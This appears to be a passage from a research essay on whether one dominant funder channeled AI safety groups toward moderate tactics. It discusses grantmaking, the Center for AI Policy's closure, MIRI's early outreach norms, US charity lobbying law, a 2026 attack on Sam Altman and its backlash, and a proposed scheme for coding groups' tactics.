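By 2026 the main constraint on AI safety funding had become grantmakers' time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work that year but had too few staff to investigate all the opportunities. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organizations that could each use another $10 million.

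Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving might approve of an organization that still lacked money. The organization might want a wider range of donors, or extra money might do some good there but more elsewhere. It might only recently have become able to spend more, or it might be waiting for a grantmaker to become available. So a funding gap doesn't prove disapproval. Brakeline, for example, could still have six members in 2026 because nobody had found time to read its application.

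Scarce staff time can still lead some kinds of work to grow faster than others, because grantmakers choose what to investigate first. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes approving $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The organization also expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. If those bets are mostly research, campaigns will grow more slowly.

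Rejected groups could apply to other funders, and Muehlhauser has said he wants more large funders with different strategies. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, more than twice the 2024 amount. But other AI safety funders were much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety donations at $400 million, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $30 million from Macroscopic Ventures.

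### Good Ventures and the political right

One of Muehlhauser's admissions shows that merit was not the only consideration. In his post about the AI grants, he called policy work aimed at conservatives especially urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several funders. He did not say whether Good Ventures was among them. When a commenter asked, he acknowledged that Good Ventures had indicated some time before that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy.

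He said the boundary was fuzzy and might move. Good Ventures still paid for work that engaged Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships, and other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-center groups. He said his team could not find enough promising projects, as was true in AI governance generally. A critic in the same discussion replied that Good Ventures' reluctance would still discourage founders, because the other donors rejected most of the projects that Open Philanthropy sent them. Muehlhauser had also said that they rejected most of them, but added that Open Philanthropy's recommendations often led to a group being funded in the end.

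The exception shows that a donor's preferences could limit what Open Philanthropy's staff funded from their main source of money, whatever the staff thought of a proposal. It does not show that those preferences moderated anyone's tactics. Suppose two groups each ask for $500,000 to lobby Congress for the same law on safety audits. One employs former Republican aides and the other former Democratic aides, and neither would ever hold a demonstration. If Good Ventures funds only the second group, the field moves to the left politically, but its tactics stay the same.

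Muehlhauser's comments would be evidence of channeling only if they showed that the excluded conservative groups were more confrontational than the funded groups, or that Good Ventures also objected to certain tactics. They show neither, but they do make an unannounced limit on protest more plausible, since outsiders learned of the limit on conservative advocacy only because somebody asked.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

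People on both sides can cite the end of the Center for AI Policy in 2025. When it introduced itself, the center said it would be explicit with policymakers about extinction risk, and that it wanted the US government to be able to shut down AI development in an emergency. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported it, but Open Philanthropy did not.

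The group held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It ran eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers and publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft legislation, including one that strengthened the powers of a safety office, but none of those bills passed. The former staff member admits that nobody really knows how much the group achieved. It was building relationships for a future crisis, when Congress might suddenly want a plan, and it closed before one came.

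Its funding collapsed quickly. Green-Lowe recalls that in 2024 several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang declined to support the group, besides the five funders that rejected it. By May it needed about $133,000 a month and had $150,000 left. Some who refused told Green-Lowe that other opportunities looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective approach. Others had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding. None gave him specific criticism of its work.

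Confrontational tactics don't explain this reversal well, because the group was lobbying Congress and talking openly about catastrophe both before and after donors stopped being generous, and its tactics had barely changed. Its model bill had even become milder, giving private auditors a larger role and regulators a smaller one. Donors may have reacted to the departure of a co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in the spring of 2024, or to hostile press coverage that linked AI safety groups to their wealthy backers. If that coverage made donors avoid visible political work, its effect would be a kind of channeling.

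The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's refusal is also hard to attribute to the group being too bold, since the institute itself advocates halting the development of superintelligence. But it is mainly a research and advocacy organization and may have had little money to give away.

The former staff member offers three explanations for the closure: the group was not very effective, funders set too high a bar for advocacy, and structural biases favored research. While he was writing, several people familiar with the funders told him the group's own shortcomings mattered most, and he came to give that explanation more weight. The group had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

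His change of mind deserves some weight because it went against his own interest. He had worked for the group and was writing to win more money for advocacy. But people close to the funders may have been repeating the funders' reasons, and "shortcomings" can include a judgment that blunt talk about extinction was unwise. He also didn't drop the other explanations, and still thought the bar was too high. He estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 percent, and was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent.

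Funders did support some advocacy. Good Ventures made a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies Congress, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That group covers present harms as well as catastrophic ones and had built the biggest team in the area, so Open Philanthropy may have preferred its broader message, its experience or both. In June 2025, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported both the closure of the Center for AI Policy and the official launch of the Alliance for Secure AI, a new AI safety advocacy group.

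The closure could still be an example of selective growth. The former staff member knew of no other advocacy group that was developing such ambitious federal legislation at the time. The group had also planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington for a day of action in the fall of 2025, the closest it would have come to using outside tactics. To decide between the explanations, an investigator would need the funders' internal assessments and a comparison with research institutes that had similar management problems. If those institutes kept their grants, funders held advocacy groups to a higher standard, and the investigator would then have to ask whether the extra risks of advocacy justified it.

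### How to test the merits explanation

If moderation was a sincere strategic choice, moderate groups with no tie to Open Philanthropy should also justify it by the risk of polarization, lasting bad laws or lost credibility. Their internal documents should show that they held these reasons before any contact with the funder. The Center for AI Policy partly meets this test, because it decided for strategic reasons not to ask for a pause and had no Open Philanthropy grant. But it was applying for one, so its leaders may have adjusted their demands in anticipation. Groups that live on membership fees or government contracts and never sought the funder's money would be a cleaner test.

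The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* might help test whether funders and groups chose moderation on its merits. In late 2022, researchers approached 229 people with knowledge of the field and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. If funders and groups did choose moderation on its merits, respondents without financial links to Open Philanthropy should have been about as wary of any goals that involved public pressure as its grantees were. But agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because Open Philanthropy had helped build the field the researchers sampled.

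Sincere strategists should also change course when the facts change, even if their donors stay the same. The case for waiting weakens as transformative AI seems closer, so they should spend more on public persuasion. There are some signs of this at Coefficient Giving. It has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and one project it wanted someone to start in 2026 was a scorecard of AI companies, which could put public pressure on them. But its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organization for technical research. If its staff come to expect transformative AI within two or three years and still fund almost no campaigns, the value of waiting will not be a good enough reason.

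Finally, a funder that judges tactics by their results should support confrontation in causes where it works. Coefficient Giving also funds farm animal welfare, where some groups publicly pressure food companies to change their practices. Grants to such groups would suggest that its caution about AI campaigns comes from a judgment about AI politics. If it avoided funding these groups too, a general dislike of confrontation would be a more likely explanation.

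## The case that norms, law and careers kept the field cautious

AI safety groups may have avoided protest for reasons that would have applied under any funder. The field's founders preferred small, expert audiences years before Open Philanthropy had an AI program. US tax law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. People who hope to work at AI companies, or who have friends there, may risk their job prospects or friendships by demonstrating outside them. If these pressures were strong enough, a field with 20 equal donors would have protested about as little as a field with one dominant donor.

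### Early reluctance to seek a mass audience

On New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he then believed that such an AI could save humanity from nanotechnology weapons. He worried that publicity would turn people against the project. His hopes included no interference from politicians and "no fad television programs about the Singularity", his name for the arrival of such an AI. He wanted to recruit programmers and rich people in Silicon Valley instead, though he doubted that the idea would stay within those circles for long. The next day, in a list of communication rules called *Memetics*, he advised speakers to shock an audience noticeably without scaring it away.

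Moskovitz's money cannot have influenced this advice, since he did not co-found Facebook until 2004. But Yudkowsky was trying to prevent opposition to AI, which protesters now try to create. His institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), only began working on the dangers of AI in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff. After that it had less reason to fear public alarm, which had been one of the original reasons for mostly addressing people interested in technology. It still mostly addressed them, and this was before any large AI safety funder existed.

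MIRI did seek some publicity. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that reached thousands of people. Some sympathizers thought it handled publicity badly. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on LessWrong, warned that claims that sounded incredible could put people off the whole subject. In 2014 its author added that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of MIRI.

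In April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach (MIRI 2013). It said that more outreach might not achieve much, and that research centers at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. MIRI turned instead to mathematical research because it expected mathematicians to take an interest in a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about AI risk.

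MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that, as part of its remaining outreach, staff had given talks to audiences of 15 to 50 people and held two public events. They invited several major journalists to each event, but no major stories followed. Talks at an effective altruism conference brought in some donations, but MIRI had no specific evidence that the other talks had helped its mission beyond keeping existing supporters in touch. It blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener has to accept before the conclusion makes sense. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* worked better. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 copies of the opening chapters, and the novel had become the most common way for new donors and researchers to discover the institute.

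Some supporters disagreed. In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong discussion from 2013, a reader argued that the institute's top priority should be a short, simple document that could persuade many people. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, replied that the institute had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which accomplished nothing. He guessed that moving five people to useful action might take 1,000 pamphlets about wells in Africa but 100,000 about AI. The reader answered that one failed pamphlet proved little, and that he had persuaded intelligent people to take the danger seriously in less than an hour.

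Muehlhauser's guess implies one useful person for every 20,000 pamphlets. That is a poor result for an institute that needs a handful of mathematicians and donors. At the same rate, a national campaign that reached 20 million people would find 1,000 such people, and it would also benefit from supporters who only signed a petition or telephoned a legislator. His argument was therefore a weak reason for the whole field to avoid campaigns, even though it was a good reason for MIRI to stop printing pamphlets.

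Standing with researchers also mattered. Another participant in the discussion wanted MIRI to win over senior academics next, so that junior researchers could work on its problems "without ruining their careers". That became more delicate in 2014 and 2015, when newspapers began covering the subject. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticized CNET and the BBC for covering an open letter on AI without quoting any of the researchers behind it. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, objected to news coverage of long-term risks and blamed it on *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. This prompted a rebuttal in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, Bostrom worried that AI developers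 might band together and deny the risk if critics portrayed them as villains.

People in the field also defend quiet work by arguing that excitement about powerful AI draws money and talent into building it. The early texts contain little evidence that this was an original motive. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted AI sooner. In the 2013 discussion, the reader who favored mass persuasion noted that a mathematical breakthrough might bring AI closer and do harm, but he was arguing for campaigning instead of research. The field did have its own example of the danger. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. But that introduction was private, so it is a better argument against befriending AI developers than against talking to the public.

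The early norm also allowed publicity. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, reported that more than 1,000 media pieces covered its research in 2014. According to the university's submission to REF 2021, a national assessment of British research, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sold more than 250,000 copies. When Bloomberg published an editorial on the dangers of AI in August 2014, LessWrong users welcomed it in *FAI PR tracking well* and discussed contacting the editors. MIRI noted with approval that public outreach about its concerns had "massively increased" that year while its own had declined. These people were happy for a professor to explain the danger in a book or for a famous physicist to mention it to a journalist, but they avoided recruiting the general public to act.

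### The fidelity model and Grace's essay

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, later turned a similar preference into a theory. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, ranked ways of communicating by how much of a complicated idea they preserve. A heated argument on Twitter can't cover many ideas or explore them in depth, brings little useful feedback, and happens where people are unlikely to change their minds. A long conversation or a multi-day conference does well on all four counts.

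Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Philosophers had written long papers on when this is true, including whether it matters that somebody else would otherwise do the same job. Newspapers reduced the idea to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan feared that such coverage would make people aware of effective altruism without making them like it, leaving fewer who might ever join. The Centre was therefore skeptical of the mass media.

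The fidelity model was designed for a movement that wanted members who understood a whole way of thinking. It suits a political campaign less well, because a demand to stop training larger AI models can be stated accurately in a headline, and a voter can support it without knowing any decision theory. The fidelity model still spread well beyond one organization. *Why we’re getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, written by someone who had trained more than 500 activists, calls it widely referenced in effective altruism. People worried about AI also commonly valued precision. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, remembered nuanced views as the norm in public discussion of AI risk until a year or two earlier, and contrasted that culture with one of slogans and memes.

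By late 2022 some members of the field were asking why it so rarely discussed slowing AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, wrote that in her experience people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the possibility, and she agreed with another writer who saw a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Over many months of conversation, people had given her their reasons for not pursuing a slowdown. Some were strategic: a slowdown in America would let less careful developers win, worldwide coordination was hopeless, and regulators did not understand the technology. Others were about relationships, since asking for slower progress seemed like a betrayal of AI developers who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill it needed.

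She also suspected motives that people would be less ready to defend. Some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their lives. Some disliked being on the same side as Luddites, or found building a mind too interesting to oppose. Others thought of sabotage or terrorism when they heard "slow down AI", and dropped the subject before considering more ordinary options, such as asking companies to agree on when to pause.

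Grace then showed that at least one of the respectable reasons, "we would lose the race", was weaker than its popularity suggested. In an ordinary arms race, building is always the better choice. She changed the game so that any building brings a 50 percent chance of disaster. A player loses one unit by building, everyone loses ten in a disaster, and a player who builds alone and survives takes ten from the other. A lone builder then loses one unit on average, so a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too. If the other player builds, holding back loses ten on average and building loses six, so building is better. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the danger and on what the other side will do, and people who made the race argument had usually worked out neither.

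Grace does not mention funders in any of the reasons she lists. This is some evidence against channeling, because she was looking for unflattering explanations and recorded several. But she described only her own part of a large community, and she asked about attention to an idea rather than about tactics. People also may not notice that a lack of grants has made a subject seem less worth discussing.

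### Whether money kept the norm alive

The plan of 2000 and MIRI's decision of 2013 came before Open Philanthropy's AI program began in 2016, so the program's money cannot have caused the norm behind them. The fidelity model came a year after the program began and is much weaker evidence. Texts from 2014 and 2015 are less clear-cut than their dates suggest. Open Philanthropy (2014) records a call that April about how much more money the Oxford and Cambridge centers could use. Two months later, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) promised further cuts to outreach and said the institute wanted to learn what it would have to do to win large grants in the future. MIRI was therefore already thinking about what grantmakers like.

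However, MIRI's reasons for cutting outreach hadn't changed since 2013, so the hope of a grant isn't needed to explain the cut. The new focus on research didn't guarantee a grant either. Open Philanthropy later declined to recommend $1.5 million a year for MIRI because it judged that the institute's research had made limited progress and had little potential to reduce the risks. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) also describes a division of labor in which other organizations carried out public outreach and spoke to policymakers. A field that thought funders disliked publicity would be unlikely to divide its work this way.

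The norm predates Open Philanthropy's funding, but not donor funding in general. Thiel was already MIRI's lead donor when DeepMind was looking for its first investor. Yudkowsky had written in 2000 that foundation-funded projects would probably be "tuned to the preferences of those particular foundations". Nothing in the early strategy papers suggests that any donor asked for less publicity, but a full test of whether the norm came before the funding would also have to include the early donors.

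Even if funding did not create the norm, it may have preserved and spread it. MIRI was a small institute in 2013, and its choices did not bind anyone else. Muehlhauser, who led it from 2011 to 2015 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, later ran AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. A preference that had guided a few people's work could then influence how a much larger organization spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If the norm shaped the funding, which then shaped the field, knowing that the norm came first would not settle how much of the field's later caution was due to funding.

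Tests of whether funding sustained the norm of caution should focus on the period after the reasons for it weakened. Doubts about whether the public would understand AI risk were easier to justify in 2013 than after ChatGPT had reached 100 million users. Groups that depended on a cautious funder should have abandoned the norm more slowly than other groups if funding sustained it, and at about the same speed if only habit did.

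Suppose an investigator finds 20 groups that all avoided public campaigns in 2022 for the reasons MIRI had given. Ten depend on the dominant funder and ten do not. By 2025, six of the independent groups have started campaigning. If six of the dependent groups have also started, the funder made no visible difference. If only two have, funding is a good candidate to explain the gap, but the funder may also have picked groups that were already more attached to the norm. The investigator would therefore have to measure each group's attachment to the norm before its first grant and adjust for it in the comparison.

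Another check would be to look at founders from outside the community, such as former labor organizers, who have not spent years on LessWrong learning to be cautious. If they become quieter after they start applying for grants, the norm alone cannot be responsible. If culture is the main cause, volunteers who grew up in the rationalist community and never wanted a grant should be as wary of slogans as paid staff.

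MIRI's later history fits the idea that the norm could lapse without a push from a funder. MIRI had helped establish the preference for research, but its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said that policy and communications would probably become a higher priority. It gave up that preference while it had money, since *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update* reported enough reserves to last about two years. But secure reserves may have allowed it to change, as the channeling hypothesis would predict. MIRI had also become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, which gave it a reason to change course that had little to do with money or habit.

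### What US charity law allows

Tax law is a more concrete constraint than a norm, and it applies equally to every US charity. Most American AI safety nonprofits fall under one of two sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) organization works for charitable, educational or scientific purposes. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the organization may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization can lobby for its cause without limit and take some part in elections, but its donors generally get no deduction. For a donor who saves tax at 35 percent, a $1 million gift costs $650,000 after tax if it goes to a 501(c)(3) and the full $1 million if it goes to a 501(c)(4).

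Stricter rules apply to private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. A foundation owes a penalty tax if it spends money on lobbying or earmarks a grant for it. It can still support a charity that lobbies by giving money for general costs, as long as it does not earmark any of the grant for lobbying. If the grant is for a particular project, it can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. For a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, the limit is $400,000, and the charity has to raise the rest elsewhere.

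Foundations can also give to 501(c)(4) groups for charitable work if they supervise how the group spends the money, but many choose to avoid the effort. The former Center for AI Policy staff member who wrote about its closure estimates that such legal and practical barriers make about 38 percent of US giving unavailable to 501(c)(4) groups. These rules restrict very rich donors less than their foundations, because the donors can give personally and forgo the tax deduction.

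A 501(c)(3) charity can get an exact limit on its lobbying by filing a one-page form to choose the "expenditure test". Otherwise, its lobbying must not be "substantial", a term the law leaves vague. Under the expenditure test, a charity may spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends each year on its charitable purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million in lobbying. A charity that spends $2 million a year on those purposes may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of a charity's limit, or $62,500 in this example, may go to appeals to the public.

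A 501(c)(3) charity the size of the Center for AI Policy, which needed about $1.6 million a year, could legally spend up to about $230,000 of that on lobbying. That would pay for one or two experienced lobbyists and their overheads, but not for an organization that exists mainly to lobby. A charity that exceeds the limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that overspends heavily over several years can lose its tax exemption. The law is a good explanation for why a charity would hire far more researchers than lobbyists.

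The lobbying limit is a poor explanation for the lack of protest, because most protests are not lobbying. Spending counts as lobbying if it pays for telling legislators, their staff or other officials involved in making a law what to do about specific legislation. It also counts if it pays for an appeal to the public that takes a side on specific legislation and urges people to act on it, for example by contacting their representatives. Suppose Brakeline, the hypothetical protest group, is a 501(c)(3) charity with a budget of $2 million. If it spends $40,000 on leaflets asking people to telephone their senators in support of a named bill, it uses almost two-thirds of its $62,500 limit for appeals to the public. If it spends $40,000 on a demonstration outside OpenAI's offices to ask the company to stop training larger models, it uses none of the limit, because it is addressing a company rather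 than legislators. Under the expenditure test, the demonstrators' unpaid time doesn't count either.

Brakeline could therefore spend nearly its entire budget on lawful demonstrations against companies, but only an eighth of it on persuading Congress to pass a bill. If tax law had determined the field's tactics, American charities would have had more reason to picket AI companies than to lobby Congress. Climate and animal welfare charities are subject to the same law, and many of them protest, so the law cannot by itself explain why AI safety was quieter than those fields.

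Tax law treats civil disobedience differently. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service denied tax exemption to an antiwar group that urged demonstrators to break the law. That ruling gives any tax-exempt group a reason to avoid tactics like those of Stop AI's protesters, who blocked the doors of OpenAI, and gives its funders a reason to insist that it does. The ruling does not apply to lawful demonstrations such as PauseAI's.

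Charities may still hold back because they believe the law is stricter than it is. In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that nonprofits lose their status if they engage in political lobbying, and he proposed a separate organization to do it, although Congress had created the expenditure test in 1976. Boards and lawyers who share this belief may keep a charity well below its limit, or may stop anything that looks political, including lawful demonstrations. Tax returns can help show how common this is, since charities that choose the expenditure test must report both their lobbying costs and their limits. If a charity uses only 5 percent of its limit year after year, the limit isn't what restrains its lobbying.

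### Careers and friendships

Career worries can discourage protest among people who have never applied for a grant. Someone trained in machine learning who wants to make AI safer will find many of the best-paid jobs, and the most powerful models to study, at the companies that protesters want to restrain. An employer that looks up an applicant may find an arrest or a photograph of a demonstration outside its own offices. The prospect of this can deter people even if no employer has threatened them.

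People also move between funders, research groups and companies. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that studied how soon and how dangerously AI might transform the world. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He showed his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. That is ordinary courtesy, and nothing suggests that either organization changed what he wrote. But people whose past and future employers are in the same small field will usually consider both before criticizing either in public.

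Friendship works in a similar way. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes's view that a push to slow AI through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers regard safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. She replied that many AI researchers also fear a catastrophe, and that asking them for caution is no betrayal. She added that the safety community's need for good relations with developers is no reason for everybody else to stay quiet. Her reply may be right, but safety advocates would still find it unpleasant to argue with friends who work on AI.

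The backgrounds of the people who started protest groups fit this explanation. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organization PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and came from a think tank that worked on wild animal welfare. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, had climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, was an entrepreneur. None of them was giving up a promising future as a researcher at an AI company. But they were further from the grantmakers' social circle than most AI safety researchers were, so their backgrounds are also compatible with a funding effect.

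Studying volunteers could help separate the effect of careers from that of funding, because no grantmaker pays their salaries. An investigator could ask members of a group such as PauseAI how worried they are about AI, where they work, and how often they demonstrate. If software engineers demonstrate much less than equally worried nurses and teachers, careers probably matter. If they demonstrate as often, fear for their jobs is less likely to explain why paid staff are cautious. However, Open Philanthropy paid for career advice and fellowships that encouraged people to seek jobs in government, research and AI companies, so some of the careers that people now hesitate to risk exist partly because of its grants.

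### The backlash after the attack on Sam Altman

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The 20-year-old accused of the attack allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Reporters soon found that he had used PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages there in two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

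The attack still did them harm. Elmore was on her way to a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she spent part of that week answering questions about a man who, as far as she knew, had little to do with her group. Goldman quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, who argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism directed against technology, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Stop AI was especially exposed because one of its founders had allegedly assaulted a fellow leader in 2025, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. The group says it removed him that year.

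This pressure did not depend on Good Ventures. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns against the AI companies. A protest group with no grants would have faced the same questions from reporters, and its volunteers might have felt the same unease. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. But she argued that nonviolent protest had become more important because it gave people something other than violence to do. Stop AI intended to keep demonstrating at the companies' headquarters.

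The backlash therefore shows that confrontation brings penalties that no funder imposes, but neither group announced in the days after the attack that it would stop protesting. The backlash also came too late to explain the field's earlier caution, although fear of such a backlash may have influenced people long before. It could also affect protest groups through their funding, if donors who had tolerated demonstrations now decide that the risk to their reputations is too great. To distinguish a direct effect from one that works through donors, an investigator would have to find out whether protest groups softened their language before or after their funders reacted, and whether groups funded by small donations softened theirs as much as groups funded by grants.

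## Measuring tactics and dependence on a funder

Testing these explanations requires measuring how moderate each group's tactics are and how much of its money comes from one funder. People in the field disagree about both. A lobbyist who privately asks legislators to ban superintelligence is moderate by one standard and radical by another. Estimates of the largest funder's share also vary because they use different lists of donors and different definitions of AI safety.

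### How Jenkins and Eckert measured the Black movement

Jenkins and Eckert's 1986 study is the obvious model because it measured both tactics and funding for one movement, using grant records and newspaper reports of protests between 1955 and 1980. According to *Organizational Issues*, they used the dates to judge whether outside money had started the movement. They looked at which organizations received money, and which issues the movement pursued around the peak in funding, to judge whether the money had co-opted or channeled it.

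They could conclude both that money had made organizations more moderate and that the movement had kept its Black Power agenda, because an organization can adopt less disruptive methods without changing its goals. A single score for "radicalism" would not have separated methods from goals.

Jenkins later described the newspaper method in detail in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (2003), written with Jacobs and Agnone. They used story abstracts in the New York Times Index for 1948–54 and 1971–97, and the sociologist Doug McAdam's counts for the years between. They counted marches, sit-ins, rallies, freedom rides and boycotts, but not riots, conferences, speeches or press releases. A protest that lasted several days normally counted once. Two people coded every event independently and settled their differences by discussion. The team also matched its coding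 to McAdam's for 1955 and 1970, the first and last years of his series. The count peaks at 240 protests in 1965 and averages about seven a year from 1976 to 1997.

An AI safety version of the study would have to count speeches, meetings and press releases, because they make up much of what AI safety groups do. It would also have to rely less on newspapers, which tend to cover protests that are large, controversial or violent. Jenkins and colleagues hoped that using one newspaper throughout would at least keep this bias steady, but journalists' interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT came out. A dozen people protesting outside an AI company's office were far more likely to make the news in 2025 than in 2019. Police records, photographs and the groups' own event pages would be a better starting point, with press reports as a check.

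Comparing only the dates of grants and protests can also mislead. The 2003 study accounts for about 91 percent of the year-to-year variation in its measure of protest without using any data on funding. Each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 11 percent fewer protests, probably because people with allies in office have less need to march. A model with ten or so explanatory variables and only 50 years of data will often fit well, so the close fit doesn't rule out an effect of funding. But a decline in protest after grants arrive may come from better access to power. A study of AI safety should therefore record each group's access to officials as well as its income.

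Tactics can also affect funding. *Organizational Issues* describes research by Herbert Haines, who tracked the income of Black organizations. Funding for the moderate ones grew between 1950 and 1970, and Haines concluded that militant protest had caused some of the growth. An investigator who saw only annual totals might think that the money had produced the moderation. Recording grants and protests by month would make that mistake less likely.

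Small early grants are also hard to assess, because they barely show up in a chart of dollars but may have affected what came later. Barker's *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* (2010) quotes a later study by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, which found that foundation support for movements from 1953 to 1990 was "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest. Barker, a critic of liberal foundations, thinks their role is harder to judge. In 1953 foundations made only four grants to social movements, worth $85,700 in all, but one went to the Highlander Center, a training school that later prepared leaders for the civil rights movement.

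### A coding scheme for AI safety groups

Minkoff (1995) offers a starting point for coding tactics. She distinguishes social protest, which uses means outside ordinary institutions, from institutional advocacy, which uses routine ones. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee is her example of the first, and the NAACP of the second. The distinction covers a group's methods but not its demands. In the environmental movement, moderate methods and moderate demands tended to go together. Walker cites research showing that foundations favored professional organizations and also milder ideas, such as nature preservation over environmental justice. In AI safety, one is often moderate without the other, as with ControlAI.

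A coder should therefore score form of action, demand and bluntness about extinction separately. One possible scale is:

| Score | Form of action | Demand | Bluntness about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Research or training | None | No mention of catastrophe |
| 1 | Private advice or lobbying | Disclosure or voluntary steps | General terms such as "serious risks" |
| 2 | Advertising, petitions or other public campaigning | Binding rules, such as audits | AI might kill everyone |
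| 3 | Protest | A pause, halt or ban | AI probably will kill everyone unless something changes |

The coder also records the target, or whoever the group wants to act: researchers, officials, companies, the public or nobody in particular. Targets have no natural order, so the coder labels them instead of scoring them. Civil disobedience needs a separate mark because funders and tax authorities treat it differently from a lawful march.

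The scores for form and demand should be kept separate, because a funder may object to one and not the other. A march that asks a company to publish its safety tests scores 3 for form and 1 for demand. A private meeting that asks a minister to ban superintelligence scores 1 for form and 3 for demand. Both add up to 4, but a funder who dislikes crowds would object only to the march, and one who dislikes bans would object only to the meeting.

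Statements are the easiest to code, but groups rewrite their websites, so the coder should use archived copies from the year being studied. Press releases show what a group chose to publicize, and event records show what it did. In the United States, federal lobbying reports list the issues and bills that registered lobbyists worked on. The British register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so it would normally miss meetings between ControlAI's own staff and legislators.

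Researchers who code a group's tactics from its mission statement alone can miss important activities. Public First Action, an American AI safety group, says it aims to "educate Americans on key AI issues" and advance policies that support safeguards. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the group also passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising.

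Groups also publish at different rates, so the investigator should draw the same number of items at random for each group and year. The investigator should compare items of the same kind, since a paper on chip security may have no reason to mention extinction. The results should include the highest score for form as well as the average, because a group that publishes 49 research briefings and holds one demonstration averages 0.06, almost the same as a group that never protests.

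### Checking the coders

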